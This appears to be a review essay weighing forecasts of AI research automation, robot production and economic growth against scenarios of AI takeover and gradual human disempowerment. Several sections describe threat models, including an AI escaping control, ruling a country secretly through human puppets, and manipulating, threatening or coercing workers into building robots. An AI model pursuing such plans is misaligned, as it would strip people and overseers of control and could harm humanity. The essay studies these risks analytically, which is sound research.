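Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over much of the economy's ordinary work before it can do all of a researcher's job. They argued this in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

Erdil and Barnett argue that only a small share of economic growth comes from research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research paid for by private firms and about as much to public research, or roughly a fifth in total. About half came from giving workers more capital, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. So AI that could replace human labour would add much more to output if people used it for everything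 than if they used it only for research.

Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. The others included preparing tissue samples and following safety procedures with toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI could do all 14, it could already do many jobs that are more routine.

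AI research might be an exception, because better AI could find ways to make AI better still, using the same computers. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. Erdil and Barnett considered it unlikely, because AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as researchers to think of them. They cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power were similar, they argued, the process would stall before software became ten times more efficient.

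On this view, people would get plenty of warning. Several waves of automation would put many of them out of work, and public opinion would change profoundly, before AI produced explosive growth or rapid scientific progress. People might not be much richer by then.

Much of this argument is about where AI would create the most value, but companies won't necessarily use it there first. An AI company can try a new system on its own research the day it is ready, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. That research can produce an AI that nobody can control even if the research adds almost nothing to GDP. Erdil and Barnett argue that companies have too little incentive to use AI for research because others get much of the benefit, but a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals has a strong incentive anyway.

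OpenAI's spending suggests that AI is being used on AI research before the rest of the economy. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models, but few employers would spend close to that much on AI for an accountant. Kokotajlo's argument that people use expensive AI first where they value the results most seems to apply here in a mild form.

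Medical scientists are also a poor comparison for AI researchers, who handle no toxic materials and do nearly all their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett's point about the ability to manage long, complicated projects is stronger, because AI researchers need that ability as much as anyone.

Their argument about computing power is the strongest part of the case. But the process could cause trouble even if it fizzled out. The earlier formula, for an economy in which AI supplies unlimited amounts of half the inputs, also applies very roughly to research. With an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited free researchers would make research about five times faster. Society would then have one year to adapt to changes that would otherwise have taken five.

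The two sides have since moved closer together. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in an episode of Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that even a 10–20% chance was high enough that society needed a serious plan. Erdil's median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040.

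### What AI companies have found in their own research

OpenAI's staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. The November report gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect AI to manage, so AI doesn't necessarily do 46% of the research. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

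For comparison, Korinek and colleagues put the share of all American work done with AI at 1.4% in mid-2026. The measures differ, but AI companies plainly use AI much more heavily in their research than most employers use it for anything. In that sense, AI research has already adopted AI ahead of the rest of the economy. It is harder to tell whether this makes AI improve faster, and the companies' results conflict.

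Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities rose at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

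A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International reported on in November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI may have been doing a lot of the work without changing the overall pace, or the pace may have changed since the October figures. The figures are better evidence than a remark in an interview, though they are older.

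*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, followed eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

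METR would not be surprised if the true speed were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

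### How far the forecasts have moved

The METR report greatly changed some forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office and professional work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

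Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement points to July or September 2027, and extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated points to late 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's finding, gives February 2027.

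This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these methods rely heavily on information about Anthropic. The group's record is also a reason for some caution. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model at the time, an acceleration as large as the one they now infer for November had a probability below 4%. Lifland and colleagues have not been able to work out what the model got wrong.

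Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have overreacted to the METR report. Tadepalli largely endorsed its findings at first, but now suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

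Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. AI would actually have to make researchers about 7 times faster for its help alone to explain most of the acceleration. But at that speedup, a company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

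OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff rather than go back from the latest AI to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. The whole effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, as Tadepalli expects, because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

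Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, it may not become good at everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, while those who expect slower progress have usually argued that AI will lack data about other kinds of work. An AI that was brilliant at designing AI but poor at politics, business and war would find it harder to take control from humans. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear relatively quickly once AI does all the research. Evidence from inside AI companies can't settle whether he is right, because the skills in question are used elsewhere.

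Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover within a year at around 10%. If superintelligence arrived that soon, world output would not have doubled first, because at a typical growth rate of 3% a year it rises by only about 13% in four years. Output might still take four years to double after superintelligence arrived, and only later double in a single year, so the takeoff could technically pass the 2018 test. But people would not have had the years of rapid enrichment that Christiano once expected before superintelligence.

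If such a system escaped human control in 2027, it would therefore do so long before abundance arrived. Erdil's median date of 2040 leaves much more time to get rich. At the 4–5% annual growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, American output would rise by 70–100% by then, although households might not get all of the gain.

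## Whether an AI takeover would need a robot economy first

An AI system that escaped human control in 2027 would still need people to mine the raw materials for its chips, operate the power stations and replace broken equipment in the data centres. But it could depend on these workers without taking orders from them. An AI might therefore take over before robots could do all this work, and so before they could make everyone rich.

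### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined AI as self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To keep running, it would have to use robots to maintain its power supply and data centres. To grow, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

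Whether an AI could keep itself running without people depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. If everyone died while people were still running the power stations, an AI capable of running them with robots might not get robots there in time. Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and that it more likely than not will within ten.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. An AI that didn't mind being destroyed could ignore this, but most goals are easier for an AI to pursue while it is switched on. According to The Sociable, RAND's report on the extinction risk from AI lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that if people had lost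 control for good, the AI could wait until it had everything it needed.

Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical work. Kings depended on farmers for food, but this didn't put the farmers in charge. The AI systems could also manipulate or threaten people into building the robots and factories they lacked.

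*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, from Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work, makes a stronger claim, attributed to Cotra, that an AI must be self-sufficient for any takeover to last. Its argument is that an AI endangers itself if it harms the people who maintain it. This dependence gives the AI a reason to keep those people alive and working, but no reason to obey them.

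Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, also accept that it would probably need people at first, according to The Spectator. They don't expect this to last, and argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that people would only slow a superintelligence down, even when it was building a power station.

The period of dependence could still be dangerous for the AI. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum discussion, describes a scenario in which an AI secretly rules a country through human puppets while it builds robots. The country would be most vulnerable to outside attack during this period, though other countries would first have to realise what was happening.

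### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by decades

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give very different estimates of when AI will be self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots and self-driving cars, thinks there is a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

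Lee has seen how long working machines take to spread. Six years before the conversation, Lee watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

Humanoid robots face more obstacles. Their hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot that breaks down every week can't replace a person whose body can work for decades. In most jobs it is cheaper to use a simpler machine that does 90% of the task and have a person bring it the parts. Lee therefore expects robots and people to keep working together for a long time.

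Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because much of the knowledge is only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because demand for chips is so high, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

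Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, partly supports this in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*. In his breakdown of the work in an economy devoted to building more machines, more than half of the tasks would either disappear or suit a remote worker, and only about a third need movement and skilled hands. People can already do many of those by remote control with crude grippers, so the hardware is evidently good enough if the software improves.

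Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, guesses that today's machines could not do a few per cent of tasks, such as threading floppy cables or fitting a connector by feel behind a panel. These tasks matter much more for self-sufficiency than for growth. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But an AI that needed people for those tasks could not survive without them. The economy could therefore become enormously productive while AI still had a good reason to keep people alive.

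Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and wants somebody to track that number as it falls. If it dropped to a few thousand, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. Lee doubts that it would fall so far, because some jobs require a person at a specific place, such as a mine in Chile or the top of a telephone pole.

However, Lee, who expects a much slower timeline, accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by telling people what to do through earpieces, and that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. Lee hopes people would refuse.

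### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how a robot economy might develop. Once robots can do all physical work, robot factories can build more and better robot factories, so production can grow faster and faster. Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras, microphones and earpieces so that the AI can see what they are doing and advise them, while it also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better-run firms could triple it, and that former office workers could double it again by moving into manual jobs. They round the total to about a tenfold increase. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that AI can bring ordinary workers and firms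 up to the level of the best. But directing human workers requires no new robots, so output could rise a lot while AI still depended on people completely.

In the second stage, robots replace these workers, until factories can build more factories without people. AI could become self-sufficient during this stage. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated production could at first double in about a year. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which produces nearly 50 cents of value a year for each dollar of its buildings and equipment. If it made only more buildings and equipment, it would double in about two years, and good management by AI might shorten that.

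The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines too small to see build things from very small parts. Small things can multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit fly populations, which can double in days, as a rough guide to how fast production might eventually double. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, consider such comparisons weak evidence. They argue that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult nanotechnology would be to develop. That difficulty also matters for Cotra's forecast, because Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, without needing many humanoid robots.

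Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software, because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work and companies have far more data on how people do that research. They also expect it to go more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to do so. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has been trained, but would need years to build a million robots, even with a perfect design.

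In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the same sequence. AI may be able to carry on AI research alone, though badly, within the next couple of years. About three years after that, human involvement would only hinder the research. Automating the production of chips, power and robots would come later. There could therefore be several years in which AI was much better than people at research, and perhaps at politics, but still needed them for simple physical tasks.

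### How many robots factories could make

Robot production is still far below what a robot economy would need. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
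| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't expect the trend for humanoids to be reliable, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The exact number of humanoids is also unknown. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one worldwide count of 19,100 and another of over 22,000, while a Chinese industry group claimed more than 30,000 for China alone. Another Chinese industry group put China's total at more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

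If humanoid robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and everybody wanted one, manufacturers would need time to expand production. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, though an American car plant could be converted in six to ten months. Parts could run short too. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current production of the scarcest kinds would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every one of these reducers went into humanoids.

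Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year. They find 5–10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots, so very capable AI might make faster production possible.

Kokotajlo expects that an AI takeover would need a robot economy first. In an interview with Rodriguez, he suggested that superintelligent AI could create one within months by converting car factories, much as governments converted factories in wartime. In *AI 2027*, which gives robot builders special economic zones, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is faster than the 5–10 million a year that Denain and Rivière find plausible, and two years earlier than their date.

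At 10 million robots a year, it would take only a few years to build tens of millions, roughly the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs today. So production figures alone don't rule out self-sufficient AI by 2036, provided the robots become good enough in time. But Lee's doubts about hands and repairs remain, since tens of millions of robots that broke down every week would need many people to fix them.

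### Why a robot boom might not make households rich

Binder calculates from official figures on what 402 American industries buy from one another that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017. Moorhouse interviewed Binder for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

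To grow that fast, the economy would have to put most of its output into more machines. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. Robots would remove that limit and make new factories extremely profitable. Investors would then outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first.

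If output rises from 100 to 800 but the share that people consume falls from 80% to 20%, consumption only doubles, from 80 to 160. If the share fell to 10%, consumption would stay at 80, and households would be no richer despite the eightfold increase in output.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, also by Binder, models an economy that holds consumption at today's level so that it can grow as fast as possible. By the fourth year, it invests nearly 90% of its output. Binder doesn't think a real economy would hold consumption down for that long. He treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. In more realistic versions of the model, energy production takes four to five years to double for the first time and then grows faster.

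Heavy investment could therefore delay abundance without preventing it. If output doubled again to 1,600 and people still consumed 20%, consumption would reach 320, four times its original level. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double both output and consumption every 20 months. Binder thinks everyone in the world could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, although this would take more than ten times today's physical output.

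But somebody has to decide to let people have the goods. Competing countries and companies would be reluctant to invest less than their rivals, and the owners of the machines could consume much of the output themselves. If AI systems already controlled these decisions, they might never have a reason to raise the share of output that people consume.

### Which kinds of takeover could come early

An AI that wanted to survive after killing everyone would need power stations that ran without human workers. Robots could keep them running, and the same robots could build everyone a house. The AI would probably have to wait until a large industrial boom had produced enough robots, unless it found a way to do without them. Output would be far higher by then, but households might have seen little of the increase.

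An AI could take over through politics, persuasion or control of large companies while people still did nearly all the physical work. It would then need to keep them fed, healthy and reasonably cooperative for years, and it might even make them richer after they had permanently lost control. Slow progress in robotics is a good reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone in the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence that people will stay in control.

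## Whether fast growth requires people to hand decisions to machines

People could give an AI control to make the economy grow faster, without the AI tricking or threatening anyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that growth can become explosive only if people do this. If they are right, explosive growth requires people to lose control, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first.

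### Hardware, software and human thinking

Growiec and Prettner divide the inputs to production into hardware and software. Hardware does the physical work and includes machines, computers and human muscles. Software supplies the instructions and includes human thinking and computer programs. An economy needs both, much as a haulage company needs lorries and drivers. A company with 100 lorries and 10 drivers gains nothing by buying more lorries.

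What happens next depends on whether programs can replace human thinking completely:

if they can: output ≈ output per machine × number of machines

if they can't: output ≈ F(machines, human thinking)

If software can replace the people who run machines, new computers add to the hardware and also run more software, so the economy can grow as fast as it builds computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put that rate at perhaps 20–30% a year. If machines still need people to run them, the shortage of people holds growth back, as in the Solow model.

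Growiec and Prettner count the decisions of managers, ministers and generals among the tasks that production requires. If people keep making these decisions, people remain the bottleneck. Full automation therefore has to include decision-making, and Growiec and Prettner call this an AI takeover. They expect it to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's.

Growiec and Prettner use "takeover" in two senses. In a footnote, it includes people voluntarily handing over some of their decisions to save money or keep up with competitors. Elsewhere, it means that AI makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere. The production model supports only the weaker meaning, since a company can let AI choose its suppliers and still be able to replace the AI. They also cite Growiec's earlier result that explosive growth follows even if AI fully automates only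 research. A country might then let AI run its laboratories while people stayed in charge of the army and the courts.

### Four coin tosses

Growiec and Prettner work out the chances of each outcome by asking four questions. Will transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that does all economically valuable work better than people? Will it take over? Will its goals be misaligned from the start? If they aren't, will it fail to correct them when they later turn out to be wrong? In one illustration, they give every answer a probability of 0.5.

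| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0.5 | 50% |
| Transformative AI without a takeover | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| Doom, because the AI is misaligned from the start | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Doom, because a well-aligned AI can't correct its goals later | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Abundance under well-aligned AI | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |

The total probability of doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, is 18.75%, three times that of abundance. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. In another illustration, transformative AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, but only a 10% chance of being misaligned and a 10% chance of failing to correct itself. The probability of doom falls only slightly, to 15.2%, while that of abundance rises to 64.8%.

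In Growiec and Prettner's tree of outcomes, people lose control even when things turn out well, and they depend on the AI's good intentions from then on. The tree includes no abundance without a takeover, because Growiec and Prettner use the word only for the results of explosive growth. They expect transformative AI to raise growth even without a takeover, which could make ordinary people several times richer.

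Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much risk a planner acting for all humanity should accept in exchange for explosive growth. If growth rose to 30% a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, assuming a 3% discount rate and a realistic dislike of risk. The limit is low because, in their formula, extra consumption adds little to the wellbeing of people who already have enough. Their figures imply that people start with over 99% of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could give them. A planner who valued extra consumption more would accept more risk.

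The calculation also assumes that growth without a takeover would stay at 1.75%, though Growiec and Prettner expect AI to raise it. If that growth were 5%, the same formula would lower the limit to about 0.17%, because people would gain less by giving up control.

### How much human decisions slow things down

Computer scientists have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI:

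speed-up = 1 / (human share of the time + machine share ÷ speed-up of the machines)

Suppose it takes 100 days to plan a factory, and people spend 10 of those days making decisions. If AI does the other 90 days' work in one day, planning takes 11 days, which is about nine times faster. If AI does that work instantly, planning still takes 10 days. So when human decisions take a tenth of the time, speeding up the rest can make the process at most ten times faster.

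Real projects are less orderly than this. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same law to chip design, points out that a project's length depends on which steps have to wait for others and whether people are available. A signature that takes a minute can delay a project for a week if the manager is on holiday. But a slow decision delays nothing if everyone can work on something else in the meantime.

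An economy can also grow by running more projects at once, but then people have more decisions to make. If people spend a tenth of their working hours on decisions and machines take over the rest of the work, output can rise tenfold only if everyone makes decisions full-time. Output doesn't rise at all if the same few managers keep making the same number of decisions about projects of the same size.

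The ceiling is higher if machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that research capacity could increase with unlimited computing power:

largest increase = 1 / (share of tasks that people must do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

σ is again the elasticity of substitution. If people must do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is again tenfold when σ is zero, and a hundredfold when σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy.

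Growth can be very fast until it reaches such a ceiling. An economy growing by 20% a year takes more than 12 years to become ten times larger. If household consumption kept pace, a family that spends €40,000 a year today could then spend €400,000, and most people would call that abundance. Growiec and Prettner's argument is therefore much stronger for growth that never slows down than for growth that makes everyone rich.

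### Setting goals and keeping a veto

People could also raise the ceiling by making fewer, larger decisions. For example, a housing minister could set a budget, safety standards and a list of places where nobody may build, then let AI plan the individual houses. If officials who used to approve every step checked only one in a hundred, their share of the time would fall from a tenth to a thousandth of the original total. The ceiling would rise from tenfold to a thousandfold, but nobody would check the other 99 in every hundred steps.

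*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports a version of this idea, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The minister doesn't need to understand how the AI designs a staircase, as long as the houses are safe and the minister can stop the programme if they aren't.

A veto is useful only if people notice when they should use it and can accept the consequences of using it. If AI writes a 4,000-page energy plan and another AI summarises it for a minister who has only an hour, the minister's approval may be a very weak check on the plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence.

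Competition might also remove the vetoes. Growiec and Prettner argue that companies that insist on human decisions would lose to companies that don't, and that somebody would eventually exploit any opportunity others left unused. A law could prevent this within a country by imposing the same delay on every company. Kulveit and colleagues think laws requiring human oversight might help for a while but would be hard to keep in place. The more wealth such a law cost, the more companies would try to evade it, and countries without one might become the most powerful.

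The pressure to hand decisions to machines depends on how much a competitor gains by removing the last few human decisions. A builder who can already plan a house in an afternoon gains little by planning it in a minute, but an air force or a trading firm might gain a great deal by acting a few seconds sooner. People may therefore lose control of armies and financial markets well before competition forces them to give up decisions about housing.

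### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument about competition beyond companies to whole societies. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They think a more important reason, and one that is easier to overlook, is that none of these institutions has ever been able to function without people. If AI can take over most of what people do, institutions can function without them, and people may also find it harder to influence institutions deliberately.

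Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers have money because they work. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to produce what people want, unless people got an income in some other way. Companies would still have reason to switch to AI, because they can copy it far more quickly than anyone can train an expert, and they face fewer rules when they use AI than when they employ people. The expectation of automation could also speed it up. If students expect AI to replace translators and stop training for the job, employers will run short of translators and turn to AI sooner.

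Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. AI could weaken that reason. It could also make government harder to follow if politicians asked AI which laws to pass, and AI drafted those laws and helped courts interpret them. Crime might fall, public services might improve and elections would continue, but voters might not be able to understand or challenge what the government was doing without asking another AI.

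Culture has until now depended on people to pass ideas on, so an idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear with them. AI that writes, recommends and repeats ideas could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and companies trained later models on text that included them. A little prompting was then enough to make even other companies' models adopt the same personality.

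Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that still serves its citizens can create a new weakness each time it corrects an economy that doesn't.

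| Repair | What it protects | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government pays everyone an income out of AI profits | Household consumption | People depend on a government that no longer depends on their work |
| The government restricts harmful AI content | Culture | The government gains power over what people read and believe |
| Citizens get more direct power over the government | Democracy | Anyone who can sway the public with AI can also sway the government |

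These are risks, not certainties. Many governments now pay generous pensions without becoming tyrannies, though those governments still depend on the taxes and work of the rest of the population.

Keeping a person involved in every decision might not help much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. The AI in such a team might lead people to act against their own values. If these teams were more efficient, they could still outcompete other workers, and an increasing amount of important work would conflict with what people want, even though a person took part in all of it.

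### Why switching AI off could become more expensive

Growing reliance on AI could leave people unable to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI begins by writing emails, then runs whole departments, and later manages supply chains too complicated for any person. Business gets faster, so companies need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without enormous harm. Governments would have a further reason to keep military AI running, since an army without it would be no match for one with it.

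Suppose a government believes that an AI disaster would cost the country a full year's income, and that a shutdown would remove the danger. If the shutdown costs 1% of a year's income, it is worth doing once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. If ten more years of reliance on AI raise that cost to 40%, the same government would wait until the chance exceeded 40%. It would need much stronger evidence to act, even though its attitude to risk had not changed.

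The AI could also fail without anyone shutting it down. Growiec and Prettner list this among the ways a takeover could end in disaster, because people might be unable to run or repair the machines AI had designed. They might have to rebuild much of their technology from scratch, perhaps amid violence.

People keep control of AI if they can correct or replace it, even if they can no longer do without it. No country could do without electricity, but engineers still repair the power grid, redesign it and disconnect parts of it. People could keep older AI systems ready, buy from several suppliers, and make staff practise working without AI, as hospitals test their emergency generators. These precautions cost money, so competition would discourage them, but they might be much cheaper than giving up AI or keeping a person in charge of every decision.

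### Would the owners of AI lose control too?

Davidson (2025) makes the most detailed objection to gradual disempowerment, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson, who also co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, agrees that most people might lose their economic power, but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Davidson therefore expects that if AI is not misaligned, a small number of people will end up with power. Davidson guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to aligned AI.

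Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complains that many critics accept the argument about the economy, then avoid thinking about what it means for the state and culture. Davidson, however, considers both. He argues that rich humans would still decide which culture to pay for, and asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate.

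Legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends it. An owner whose AI chooses the investments and reports on the results could end up in a similar position. British kings did resist losing their power, but Parliament's side executed one and its supporters drove out another. This suggests that powerful people would notice they were losing control and resist, but they might also fail.

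Misaligned AI makes ownership even less secure. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that an AI with insatiable goals would want people's share of an AI-run economy, even if the economy were so large that people could live well on a tiny fraction of it. In the paper's model, people's share is safe only while the AI would lose more by taking it, through conflict and the loss of human help, than it would gain. If people needed 1% of output and the AI would lose only 0.8% by taking it, the size of the economy wouldn't protect them. Laws could, but only if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage.

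Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world. People get ahead of one another by using AI that doesn't quite serve their interests, then adopt beliefs that justify this. They start to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own preferences, and choose AI advisers that play down the danger. More cautious people use AI less, so they own a smaller share of the economy each year. People lose control even though nobody seizes power and AI doesn't try to.

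*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that would place AI agents in companies with human owners, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. This is a good argument as long as elected governments can enforce their decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

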